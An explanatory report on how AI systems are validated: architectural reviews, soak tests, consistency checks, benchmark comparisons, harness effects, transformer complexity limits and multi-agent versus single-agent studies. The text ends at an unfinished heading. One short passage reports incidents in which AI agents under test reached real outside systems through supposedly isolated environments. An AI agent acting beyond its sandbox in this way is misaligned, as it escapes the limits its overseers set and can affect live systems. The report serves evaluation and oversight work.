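# Methods for validating AI systems and what each can establish

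## What it means to validate an AI system

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it does what its intended use requires. The system may be a chatbot, a program that reads X-rays, or an agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, querying a database or sending messages. Developers support their claims about such systems with four main kinds of evidence: expert reviews of the design, long periods of operation, checks that the system's records or answers agree with one another, and comparisons with other systems on the same tasks. It is difficult to work out exactly what passing one of these checks establishes.

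### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though everyday speech treats them as the same. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives definitions of both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in its glossary pages *verification* and *validation*. Verification is "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". For validation, the evidence must concern the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* and *Validation (glossary)*, two entries in an online systems engineering reference, give a shorter version from a 2015 international standard. Verification shows that "the system was built right", and validation shows that "the right system was built".

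Suppose a contract requires dictation software to get 95% of words right on a set of studio recordings. Software that gets 96% right passes verification. But if the buyer is a hospital where surgeons dictate through masks, the same software may fail validation, and more testing on the studio recordings will not reveal the problem.

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on AI testing, applies the ISO definitions to AI. Verification requires a specification, and validation also requires knowledge of the use, the context and the particular organisation. The company that trained a model seldom knows what resellers and end users will do with it, while end users know their own needs but often lack the technical insight. NIST treats testing as one of several methods for evaluating a system and defines it as a strictly specified, repeatable measurement, such as counting the correct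 answers on a fixed dataset or sending a system many queries at once to see how it copes. NIST considers formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification, generally infeasible for large models, so most evidence about them is probabilistic.

The terms are not yet settled for AI. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed this text as a draft outline. The following week, when it announced *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the agency asked for public comments on its definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Readers who see the word "validated" in an AI paper have to check what its authors mean by it.

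### The four methods

In an architectural review, experts examine a system's design (its components, their connections and their permissions) to work out what the system can and cannot do. They can do this without running the system.

In a soak test, engineers run the system continuously under realistic load, to bring out faults that appear only with time.

Internal consistency analysis is a search for disagreement among a system's records, among its answers, or among the items of a test. It uses no outside answer key.

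In a comparative evaluation, evaluators give two or more systems the same tasks and score them the same way. The baseline is the system the others are compared against. An ablation is a comparison that removes or replaces one component of a system to measure that component's effect.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, describes them as a common tool that is useful when time or expertise is limited but cannot meet every evaluation objective.

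### Why a result describes a configured system

People usually report a benchmark score as a fact about a model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, argue that the score belongs to something larger, which they call the configured system and write as

S = (M, H, E, U).

M is the model. H is the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools and controls when it retries or stops. Many papers call this a scaffold. E is the environment where the system acts, and U is the user or institution that gives the system a goal and the authority to pursue it. If any of the four changes, earlier validation results describe a different system from the current one.

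There is plentiful evidence that the harness affects results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks and found that no harness was best for all ten models. The share of tasks on which GLM-5.3 met every requirement was 13.5 percentage points higher with the harness OpenCode than with Codex, although its average scores with partial credit differed by only 1.7 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness once per task, so chance accounts for some of the smaller gaps.

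The test environment also matters. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The engineers kept the model, harness and tasks fixed and varied only the computing resources, in six steps from a strict limit to no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and scores hardly changed. Beyond that, they let the agent try methods that would have failed under a tight limit, such as installing large software packages, so the benchmark was measuring something slightly different.

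U is harder to quantify. Zhu and Cai give the example of the instruction "Handle my travel", which doesn't set a spending limit or say which airports are acceptable, so the same booking could be correct for one person and an unauthorised purchase for another. They also exclude affected people from U, because someone can suffer the consequences of a system's actions without having given it any authority.

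A test can sometimes support a claim about a model alone, but much less securely than a claim about the model and its harness together. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed agent results from 22 benchmarks and estimated how well rankings would hold up under fresh but similar test conditions. Their coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models judged across harnesses. Where too few harnesses had been tested, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient by at most 0.097.

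### What different sources can support

Evidence about AI systems appears in very different kinds of public documents. Zhu and Cai sort these documents into five categories and identify the claims each can best support and its typical blind spots.

| Kind of source | What it can best support | What it tends to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed benchmark or systems paper | Success and failure on the published tasks, with the stated model, harness, budget and scoring | Other kinds of input, live permissions, changing interfaces, incidents over long periods |
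| Peer-reviewed controlled physical experiment | Feasibility, and measured behaviour in the apparatus described | Larger scale, repeated unattended running, rare hazards, other instruments |
| Preprint or institutional technical report | A recent design, a released artefact, a provisional evaluation | Peer review, independent replication, stability of the model tested, selective reporting |
| Open technical specification | The roles, messages, state changes and security requirements it defines | Quality of implementations, adoption, correctness of content, reliability on whole tasks |
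| Developer's preview, system card or product record | Existence of the product, its stated design, the developer's own tests, disclosed limits and failures | Independent replication, full counts of attempts, fairness of comparisons, durability |

The order does not rank sources by prestige. A specification is the best possible source on the format of a message between two programs but a poor one on whether the programs get any work done. A single document can also support some of its claims better than others. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes a design for agents with built-in checks, reports 37 scoreable runs, too few for statistical inference, and describes its memory schema as "argued for rather than tested". The design argument may be sound, but it is a different kind of evidence from the runs, and a reader who cites the paper for the memory schema is relying on that argument.

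### Kinds of claim

A claim about an AI system needs as much scrutiny as its source. According to *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the first step of validation is to decide whether the claim concerns a criterion (an observable outcome, such as the share of invoices a system files correctly) or a construct (an abstract quality, such as reasoning ability), and then to state the claim explicitly. Most claims about AI systems fall into seven kinds.

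- Something cannot happen. The claim covers every input and every state the system can reach, including those that no tester thought of.
- The system keeps running. This needs a stated period, a stated load and a definition of failure.
- The system does not contradict itself. Nothing follows about whether its answers are true.
- The system performs at a given level. One has to name the tasks, the scoring and whether a single success is enough. As Zhu and Cai note, if a system succeeds with probability p and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ, so a rate of 90% becomes 59% over five attempts.
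- The system is better than an alternative. The alternative and the conditions of the comparison are part of the claim.
- The system lacks an ability, for instance the ability to break into a protected network. Here the obstacle is want of skill, whereas a claim that something cannot happen usually rests on a barrier in the design.
- The system will do well in real use. This claim reaches from the tests to the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system will actually meet.

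Making a test look realistic does not close the last of these gaps. Zhu and Cai observe that a vast generated landscape may run in a simulator that anyone can reset, while one short command to a software service may change a live bank account.

### Finding a fault and finding none

One failure refutes a claim that something never happens. If an engineer sees one customer's note in another customer's conversation, the claim that this never happens is false, however many clean conversations came before. Clean conversations do not prove the claim true, because tests can miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs independently in one conversation in a thousand, about nine out of ten test series of a hundred conversations will miss it. For the same reason, Zhu and Cai decline to infer from a lack of public reports that a type of failure is rare.

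The value of a clean result depends on how likely the check was to catch the fault if it was there, and some checks have no chance of catching it. In one run that Yao and colleagues examined, a system was asked to collect application documents. It downloaded a participant's revised résumé but overlooked a valid declaration and recorded it as missing. The system later verified the files it had selected and found that everything matched, but this check could not have found the declaration because it covered only those files.

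A single success shows that the system, as configured, can do the task, though not how often. Repeated failures don't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the testers' setup may have held it back. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 25.9 points out of 100 with the harness Goose and 65.1 with OpenCode, so anyone who tested it only with Goose would have badly underrated it.

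Evaluators need to trace even genuine failures to their causes. When Anthropic's engineers first ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing cluster, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability to solve the tasks. These were genuine failures of the system S, but it would have been a mistake to attribute them to the model M.

### An example: an assistant with a memory

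Take an invented case. A retailer deploys a customer-service assistant that remembers earlier conversations. M is a language model that the retailer licenses from a developer. H is the program that writes notes after each conversation, files them under the customer's account and looks them up at the next contact. E comprises the note database, the order system and the servers. U is the retailer, which decides what the assistant may do, such as granting refunds up to a fixed sum. The retailer makes five claims:

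1. One customer's notes never reach another customer.
2. The assistant runs for 30 days without a restart.
3. Its answers about stored facts agree across different wordings of a question.
4. It completes more tasks than the same model without memory.
5. It is dependable in real use.

No single method settles all five claims, and the retailer has to answer a question about what each one means before collecting any evidence. The first claim says that something cannot happen, so the retailer has to decide whether "reach" includes a summary that draws on another customer's notes without quoting them. The second is about continued running, so the retailer has to decide which 30 days to test, since the load is lighter in a quiet stretch of early spring than in the 30 days before Christmas.

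The third claim is only that the system does not contradict itself. Zhu and Cai point out that a system that consistently remembers a false inference is "persistent but unsafe". For example, an assistant that has stored the wrong delivery address satisfies the claim if it gives that address however the question is phrased.

The fourth calls for an ablation that keeps M the same and removes the memory from H. Zhu and Cai ask for at least this, and a report of the total compute used, whenever someone credits a gain to the harness. If the version with memory also gets more retries, gains from the retries will look like gains from the memory.

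The fifth is a validation claim in ISO's sense, and it is the vaguest. "Dependable" might mean that the assistant is always available, that it makes few errors, or that its errors are easy to correct. Until the retailer chooses one of these meanings, nobody can judge a test's construct validity, which is how well the test measures the quality it is said to measure.

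## How an architectural review works and what it can prove

A design is the first thing in a project that anyone can check against the requirements, and mistakes are easiest to correct at that stage. Abowd, Bass and colleagues (1997), in *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation*, mention an electronic funds transfer system. Early analysis of its design showed that the system could move fifty billion dollars a night, half of what its owners wanted.

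Most architectural reviews end in a list of risks. A few also produce an argument that the system's structure makes a certain event impossible, which is a much stronger result.

### The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) in the late 1990s as an orderly way to list an architecture's risks. *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) divides the method into nine steps, which typically take three days of meetings, with a break of several weeks after the first day.

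The first three steps are presentations. The review leader explains the method, the project manager explains what the business wants from the system, and the architect explains the design. In the fourth step, the architect names the main design approaches, such as a backup server to keep the system available, and nobody judges them yet.

The fifth step turns goals into scenarios. A requirement that the system be "robust" is useless to a reviewer, because no observation could refute it. The team therefore breaks each goal down into scenarios that each specify an event and a measurable response. For example, after a power cut at one site, traffic moves to the other site in under three seconds. The participants rate each scenario high, medium or low for importance and for how hard they expect it to be to achieve. Kazman and colleagues found that people could not reliably make finer distinctions.

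In the sixth step the architect traces the top scenarios through the design while the reviewers ask questions. They record four kinds of finding:

- A sensitivity point is a property of the design on which some quality strongly depends. The confidentiality of a private network, for instance, may depend on the length of its encryption keys.
- A tradeoff point is a property on which more than one quality depends. Stronger encryption improves security and slows down every message.
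- A risk is a decision that may cause trouble, or an important decision that nobody has made yet.
- A non-risk is a sound decision, together with its assumptions. A one-second deadline may be reasonable if messages arrive once a second, take less than 30 milliseconds to process and compete with only one process of higher priority. If any of those figures changes, someone has to justify the decision again.

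In the seventh step, a larger group that includes users, testers and maintenance staff proposes more scenarios and votes on them. In the eighth, the reviewers trace the scenarios with the most votes through the design, hoping to learn little that is new. In the ninth, they report the results.

Kazman and colleagues illustrate the method with a disguised real case, a system for directing troops on a battlefield. The commander's computer served up to 25 soldiers' computers over a shared radio link that carried 9,600 bits per second. If the commander's machine failed, one designated soldier's machine would take over. The reviewers noticed that the design had no way to appoint another backup after that, and recorded this as a risk. More backups would make the system more available, but keeping each one up to date would use scarce radio capacity. The number of backups was therefore a tradeoff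 point between availability and speed.

The reviewers also estimated that a soldier's machine would need 216 seconds to collect the missions, orders, positions and inventories for its new role. The requirements set no limit for this, so the reviewers borrowed the 300 seconds that the system had for starting up. With 35 soldiers the total would be 291 seconds, which is within the limit, because each of the ten extra soldiers adds 7.5 seconds. Kazman and colleagues mistakenly conclude that 35 soldiers would exceed the limit, because they put the increase at about 90 seconds. The error matters little, since they state that ATAM does not attempt to predict performance precisely. Their calculation establishes that traffic on the radio link affects the system's speed far more than anything else in the design.

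Developers can use a list of risks to decide where to look next. Bass, Nord and colleagues (2006), in *Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations*, analysed the reports of 18 ATAM reviews, which contained 99 general themes of risk. Themes about something that nobody had decided or investigated were about twice as common as themes about a poor decision. Bass and colleagues expected systems with similar goals or from similar fields to have similar risks but found no such pattern, though with only 18 reviews they could have missed a weak one.

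There is less evidence that reviews save more than they cost. Abowd and colleagues report that AT&T carried out about 300 full reviews, which took an average of 70 staff days each, and that its project managers put the average saving at 10% of project costs. At that rate, a review breaks even on a project of 700 staff days. However, the savings are the managers' impressions, and a manager cannot observe what the same project would have cost without a review.

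### Adapting the method to AI agents

ATAM suits a design that stays much the same while the system runs. Lu, Zhao and colleagues, including Kazman, argue in *AgentArcEval* (2025) that AI agents do not have this kind of stable design. A user gives an agent a broad goal, and the agent works out the subtasks and chooses its tools as it goes, so part of the system's structure exists only at run time. The agent also makes tradeoffs, such as between cost and convenience, that nobody settled in advance. It keeps changing after release, and a decision that was once a non-risk can become a risk.

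Lu and colleagues respond by directing reviewers to the guardrails, the limits a design places on an agent's choices, such as a cap on spending or a filter for personal data. Their method, AgentArcEval, keeps ATAM's scenarios but adds a review of the relevant regulations at the start and continuous monitoring after release, which can prompt new scenarios and a fresh analysis. They also supply eleven general scenarios as starting points, one each for accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability (a user's ability to challenge a decision).

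The method was tried on Luna, an assistant that gives Australian tax professionals recommendations with references to the tax office's legal database. Luna's architects, developers and product managers helped choose seven of the eleven qualities and write a scenario with a numerical target for each. For example, Luna should be at least 95% accurate, answer a question it has answered before in under a second, and filter out 99% of sensitive data.

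The original design removed private information from the user's prompt, but the reviewers saw that such information could also appear in what other components received or produced, so they extended the guardrails to all of them. They also found no way in the design for Luna to learn from feedback or for its operators to monitor it, so they added a memory and a logging layer. They recorded tradeoffs too, for example that re-ranking search results makes answers more accurate but slower and more expensive.

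The case study shows that the method can help a team notice and fill gaps, but it did not test whether the new design meets any of its seven targets. Lu and colleagues report no accuracy rate, response time or filtering rate from before or after the changes. They also do not compare their method with ordinary ATAM on the same system. Two of the nine authors work for the company behind Luna. Finding out whether the changes made Luna better would require measuring and comparing the two designs. Some of the targets may even conflict. Luna is supposed to answer a repeated question in under a second, but it must also check that the saved answer still agrees with current law, and only a timed run can show whether it does both.

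### How informal reviews are in practice

Few reviews are as orderly as ATAM. Babar and Gorton (2009), in *Software Architecture Review*, surveyed software practitioners and found that they mostly evaluated designs informally, based on experience. They rarely used reviewers from outside the project, although research strongly recommends it. *Survey Reveals the State of Software Architecture Review Practice in Organizations* (2009), a summary from PNNL, where Gorton worked, reports 235 participants. Cusick (2013), in *Architecture and Production Readiness Reviews in Practice*, cites the survey as finding that 56% of respondents reported informal reviews, 40% used checklists and only 5% used models of the system.

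The survey is old and self-reported, so it is poor evidence about AI developers today. It is still a good reason to ask questions when a developer announces that experts have reviewed an architecture. Such an announcement could describe an hour's conversation among colleagues or a three-day ATAM with outsiders. A reader needs to know who the reviewers were, which documents they saw and which scenarios they traced.

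### Arguments that something cannot happen

The strongest result a review can give is an argument that a system cannot do something because of how it is built. Suppose the retailer with the customer-service assistant also runs a program that uses a model to write product descriptions. The program has no connection to the database of customers' notes and no password for it, so it cannot read the database, whatever anyone types into the program and however capable its model is. Zhu and Cai observe that better reasoning does not determine the permissions of the tools a model uses.

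The description writer may still obtain a note indirectly. Suppose the assistant copies parts of its notes into the comments on an order, and the description writer reads those comments to learn what buyers like. A note can then travel from the database through the assistant and the order system to a public web page, even though the diagram has no arrow between the database and the description writer. To show that notes cannot reach the web page, reviewers have to follow every arrow in the diagram and establish that no route of any length leads from the database to the page.

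Even then, the argument holds only if its premises are true. The diagram must include every channel, including shared caches, log files and backups, which are easy to forget. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can also be a channel, though diagrams seldom show them as one. If a developer trains the model on stored conversations, one customer's details may reach another through the weights. Each component must also pass on only what its specification allows, and the running system must match the diagram.

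The retailer's claim that one customer's notes never reach another is harder to support, because the assistant has to read notes to do its job. A good design can make the claim easier to support. If a small lookup program takes the customer's identity from the login session and ignores anything the model writes about identity, the model cannot request another customer's notes. Reviewers can then examine a page or two of ordinary code instead of a language model. They also have to examine the program that files the notes, since a note filed in the wrong account would reach the wrong customer even if the lookup worked correctly. An instruction in the prompt to use only the current customer's notes would not support the same argument, because the model might ignore it.

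### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

Some structural arguments apply to the model itself. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token (a word or part of a word). Each layer performs many computations in parallel, but a longer input does not get more layers. This suggests that a transformer that has to answer immediately will struggle with a long task in which every step depends on the one before.

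Theorists make the idea precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. Let n be the length of the input. Two classes of problem matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The number of gates may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n², but a gate may take any number of inputs and report what the majority of them are.
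- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth may grow in proportion to log n. The number of gates again has a polynomial limit, and each gate takes only a few inputs.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can simulate any transformer of fixed depth whose internal numbers have about log n bits, where n is the input length. Such transformers can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, all of which are also in NC¹. According to *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), the result holds even at precision far higher than is practical. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds the converse, that constant-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their layers may widen as the input grows.

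Working out where five cups in a row end up after a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them, is an example of the word problem for a non-solvable group. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that such problems are NC¹-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cups problem in a single pass for lists of every length.

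*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves a similar theorem about arithmetic, again on the assumption that the two classes differ. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on their width, there is some length of expression at which no transformer within those limits can evaluate every expression correctly. The theorem does not give that length, which could be fifty symbols or fifty million. It also rules out only perfect accuracy, so a transformer within those limits could still evaluate nearly all expressions correctly.

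These limits disappear when the model can write down intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. It can record the order of the cups after each instruction and deal with one instruction at a time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, states that with polynomially many steps, one idealised kind of transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

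A few steps are not enough, however. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer that writes only about log n steps remains within TC⁰, because there are few possible texts that short. If a model writes 2 log₂ n symbols, each one of two possible symbols, there are only n² possible texts. A circuit of polynomial size can check all of them in parallel, find the one the transformer would have written and read off its answer.

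A reviewer can therefore apply the theorems to a component that must answer immediately, such as a filter that returns a single label. The conclusion depends on the harness H as well as the model M. If an engineer changes a setting to let the model write notes before it answers, the argument no longer holds.

The assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is unproven, though *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* calls it widely believed. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a related conjecture, that TC⁰ does not contain all of L, to argue that transformers cannot tell in one pass whether two points in a network are connected. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory. This conjecture is the safer assumption because it follows if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

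The assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ remains unproved, but it survived 2026, when AI-generated proofs settled several old questions in complexity theory and overturned some widely held beliefs. In March, *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) still separated what is known unconditionally from what is open for TC⁰ in general. The best-known results of the autumn concern running times, approximation and randomness, not whether constant-depth circuits can do the work of deeper ones. If TC⁰ were proved equal to NC¹, transformers without intermediate steps would still be confined to TC⁰, but the conclusions about cups and arithmetic would no longer follow. A broader limit would still apply, because *The Parallelism Tradeoff* shows that single-pass transformers cannot compute everything computable in polynomial time,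 provided that L is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

### Proofs about a particular network

Formal verification proves something about one trained network, whereas the theorems about transformers hold for any weights. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a landmark verification method, and tested it on a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. This version used 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units. Each network took five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

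Each hidden unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are passing numbers on, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of these combinations because it splits a problem into separate cases only where it has to. The user states a property, for example that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, within a certain range of distances, and approaching. The program searches for an input that violates the property. If it rules out every case, it has proved the property. For some properties, Katz and colleagues found a violation instead.

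Faster methods soon followed. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, reported a method that was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The best tools can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but not yet large language models. They are mostly used to prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the label the network gives it.

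The ACAS Xu proofs cover all of the infinitely many combinations of the five numbers within the stated ranges. They apply to one network with one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat them after any retraining. They also concern one piece of advice at a time, so they don't show that a series of such advice will keep two aircraft apart, or that the sensors supply the right five numbers. A proof can also fail in practice because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had certified.

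### Where reviews fall short

Reviewers see the documented design, which may differ from the running system. Abowd and colleagues warn that poor decisions in later design, implementation or testing can undermine a sound architecture. The documents may also be inadequate from the start. Those for the battlefield system were at first too vague for any analysis, and the contractor had to write better ones. Documents also go out of date. Cusick describes 55 checks his company carried out on software releases in the first half of 2012. In one, the computing platform had changed and the engineers had not yet updated the design diagrams.

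In incidents that came to light in 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems because supposedly isolated test environments had internet access. A reviewer who had read only the test plans would have concluded that this could not happen.

Reviewers can close part of this gap by inspecting the actual permissions and network rules, and by trying from inside the system to make a connection that the design forbids. A failed attempt is evidence only about that connection at that moment, so someone must repeat the check whenever the configuration changes.

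Learned behaviour is harder to review because it does not appear in the diagram. Luna's diagram has a box for the language model, which was GPT-4o at the time of the study. The diagram would look the same if a much less accurate model took its place. This matters most when the barrier in a structural argument is a trained model. Unlike a missing connection, which blocks all data, a trained filter for personal data blocks only what it recognises. Even if Luna met its target of filtering 99% of sensitive data, one item in a hundred would still get through.

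Reviewers find problems only in the scenarios they think of and choose to examine. In one ATAM review of a dispatching system, the participants proposed more than thirty scenarios, and Kazman and colleagues say that a team might pursue only the top five. The seven qualities in the Luna review did not include security, fairness, availability or safety, so its findings don't show how well Luna would withstand an attack. Experience helps reviewers ask better questions, but Cusick writes that his company added many of its checklist questions only after the problems they cover had reached live systems.

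## Predicting performance from a design, and how the predictions fare

A design review can show that a system has no obvious flaw, but not that it will work better than a simpler one. People may still expect it to, because a sound design usually comes with a convincing account of how it works. For example, it is plausible that a team of agents can divide up a task and that a planner can prevent wasted steps, but both accounts have turned out wrong on some tasks.

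Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, distinguish evidence of a mechanism, which shows how a cause could produce an effect, from evidence of a difference, which shows that the effect is more common when the cause is present. They argue that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose main results Echt, Liebson and colleagues published in 1991, illustrates why. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. The trial enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death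 rate even though they suppressed the extra beats. An argument from an AI system's architecture likewise provides evidence of a mechanism, but evidence of a difference can come only from a measured comparison.

AI researchers had a similar experience with the transformer. Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one codebase and compared them with the original design (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor changes or had been developed in that codebase. The inventors had usually reported gains, but these came from a single setting and often did not carry over to another.

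### Do several agents work better than one?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested the intuition that more agents help. They compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does all the work.
- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results.
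- In a decentralised team, the agents debate in rounds to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message one another.

Kim and colleagues ran these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. They kept the tools and prompts the same and set out to match the computing budget, so that any difference would come from the arrangement. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate with two kinds of team.

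| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
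| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% in the largest gain and fell from 56.8% to 17.0% in the largest loss. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but hardly any individual results were close to it. The two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them mean little.

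Records of individual runs suggest why teams failed at planning. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. Each step in such a task depends on the one before, so the team could not save time by working in parallel, and it used part of its budget on messages. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and business operations. A single agent worked through these sources one after another and covered them thinly.

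This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results. Their score for the complexity of each benchmark would not have predicted them. Finance Agent and PlanCraft scored almost the same (0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet teams did far better than a single agent on Finance Agent and far worse on PlanCraft. The score is also partly based on how much teams had lost on each benchmark, so it is not an independent prediction. Kim and colleagues conclude that the effect of using a team depends on whether a task splits into parts that agents can do separately. But they also describe SWE-bench Verified as decomposable, and every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent there. They attribute this to the single agent's already high success rate.

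The budgets may also not have matched closely. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement. But they also report that the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team, with almost the same overall success rate, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, extra computation might explain part of the gain in financial analysis. It could not easily explain the loss on PlanCraft, where the team did worse even though it would have had more resources.

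*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect teams of agents to do worse than single agents. It relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. A message from one agent to another therefore cannot contain more information about the task than its sender had, and it may contain less. In experiments with three model families and equal budgets of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts.

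But the theorem applies equally to financial analysis, where teams did much better. It bounds how much information an agent has, not how well the agent uses it, so a single agent may have access to every relevant document and still search them badly.

### Choosing a design with a fitted model

The same study also gives design reasoning some support. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as messages per turn. They tested it by cross-validation, dividing the configurations into five parts, fitting the equation to four, predicting the fifth, and repeating this for each part. The equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for an equation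 that used only the model's capability.

The equation predicted the success rates themselves much less accurately. Its cross-validated R² was 0.373, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation in performance. This is compatible with the 87%, because choosing the best arrangement requires only ranking the arrangements correctly. An equation that overestimates every success rate by 20 points can still rank the best arrangement first.

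The held-out configurations, though, came from the same six benchmarks and nine models as the rest. Kim and colleagues also tested the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using only the web benchmark. It selected the hybrid team for all three, but a different team did best each time. The equation predicted a 56% success rate for the hybrid team, which achieved 39% to 44%, while the best teams achieved 48% to 50%. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team did worse than a single agent.

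Most of the equation's predictive power comes from the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, rather than from details of the design. Those three inputs alone gave a cross-validated R² of 0.360. A developer also cannot get all of the equation's inputs from a diagram, because the single agent's success rate and the teams' coordination can only be measured by running them.

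Kim and colleagues also propose a simpler rule, that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two software benchmarks, but its statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The relevant term in the equation had a p-value of 0.004, and a low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern. The p-value rose to 0.105 when they allowed for the tendency of results from the same benchmark to resemble one another. They base their confidence on a different term, which remained statistically significant after this correction but shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well. The rule is a reasonable first guess, and a developer can test it with little effort by running a single agent before building a team.

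Their error data show that a mechanism can work without making much difference. An orchestrator that checks results should stop one agent's mistake from spoiling the final answer. On an index of how errors spread, estimated from run records, independent agents scored 17.2 and centralised teams 4.4, compared with 1 for a single agent. But the index measures extra work from coordination failures, not wrong answers. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. The index also did not significantly improve predictions of success once the equation included the other factors.

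### Does a ranking survive a change of model?

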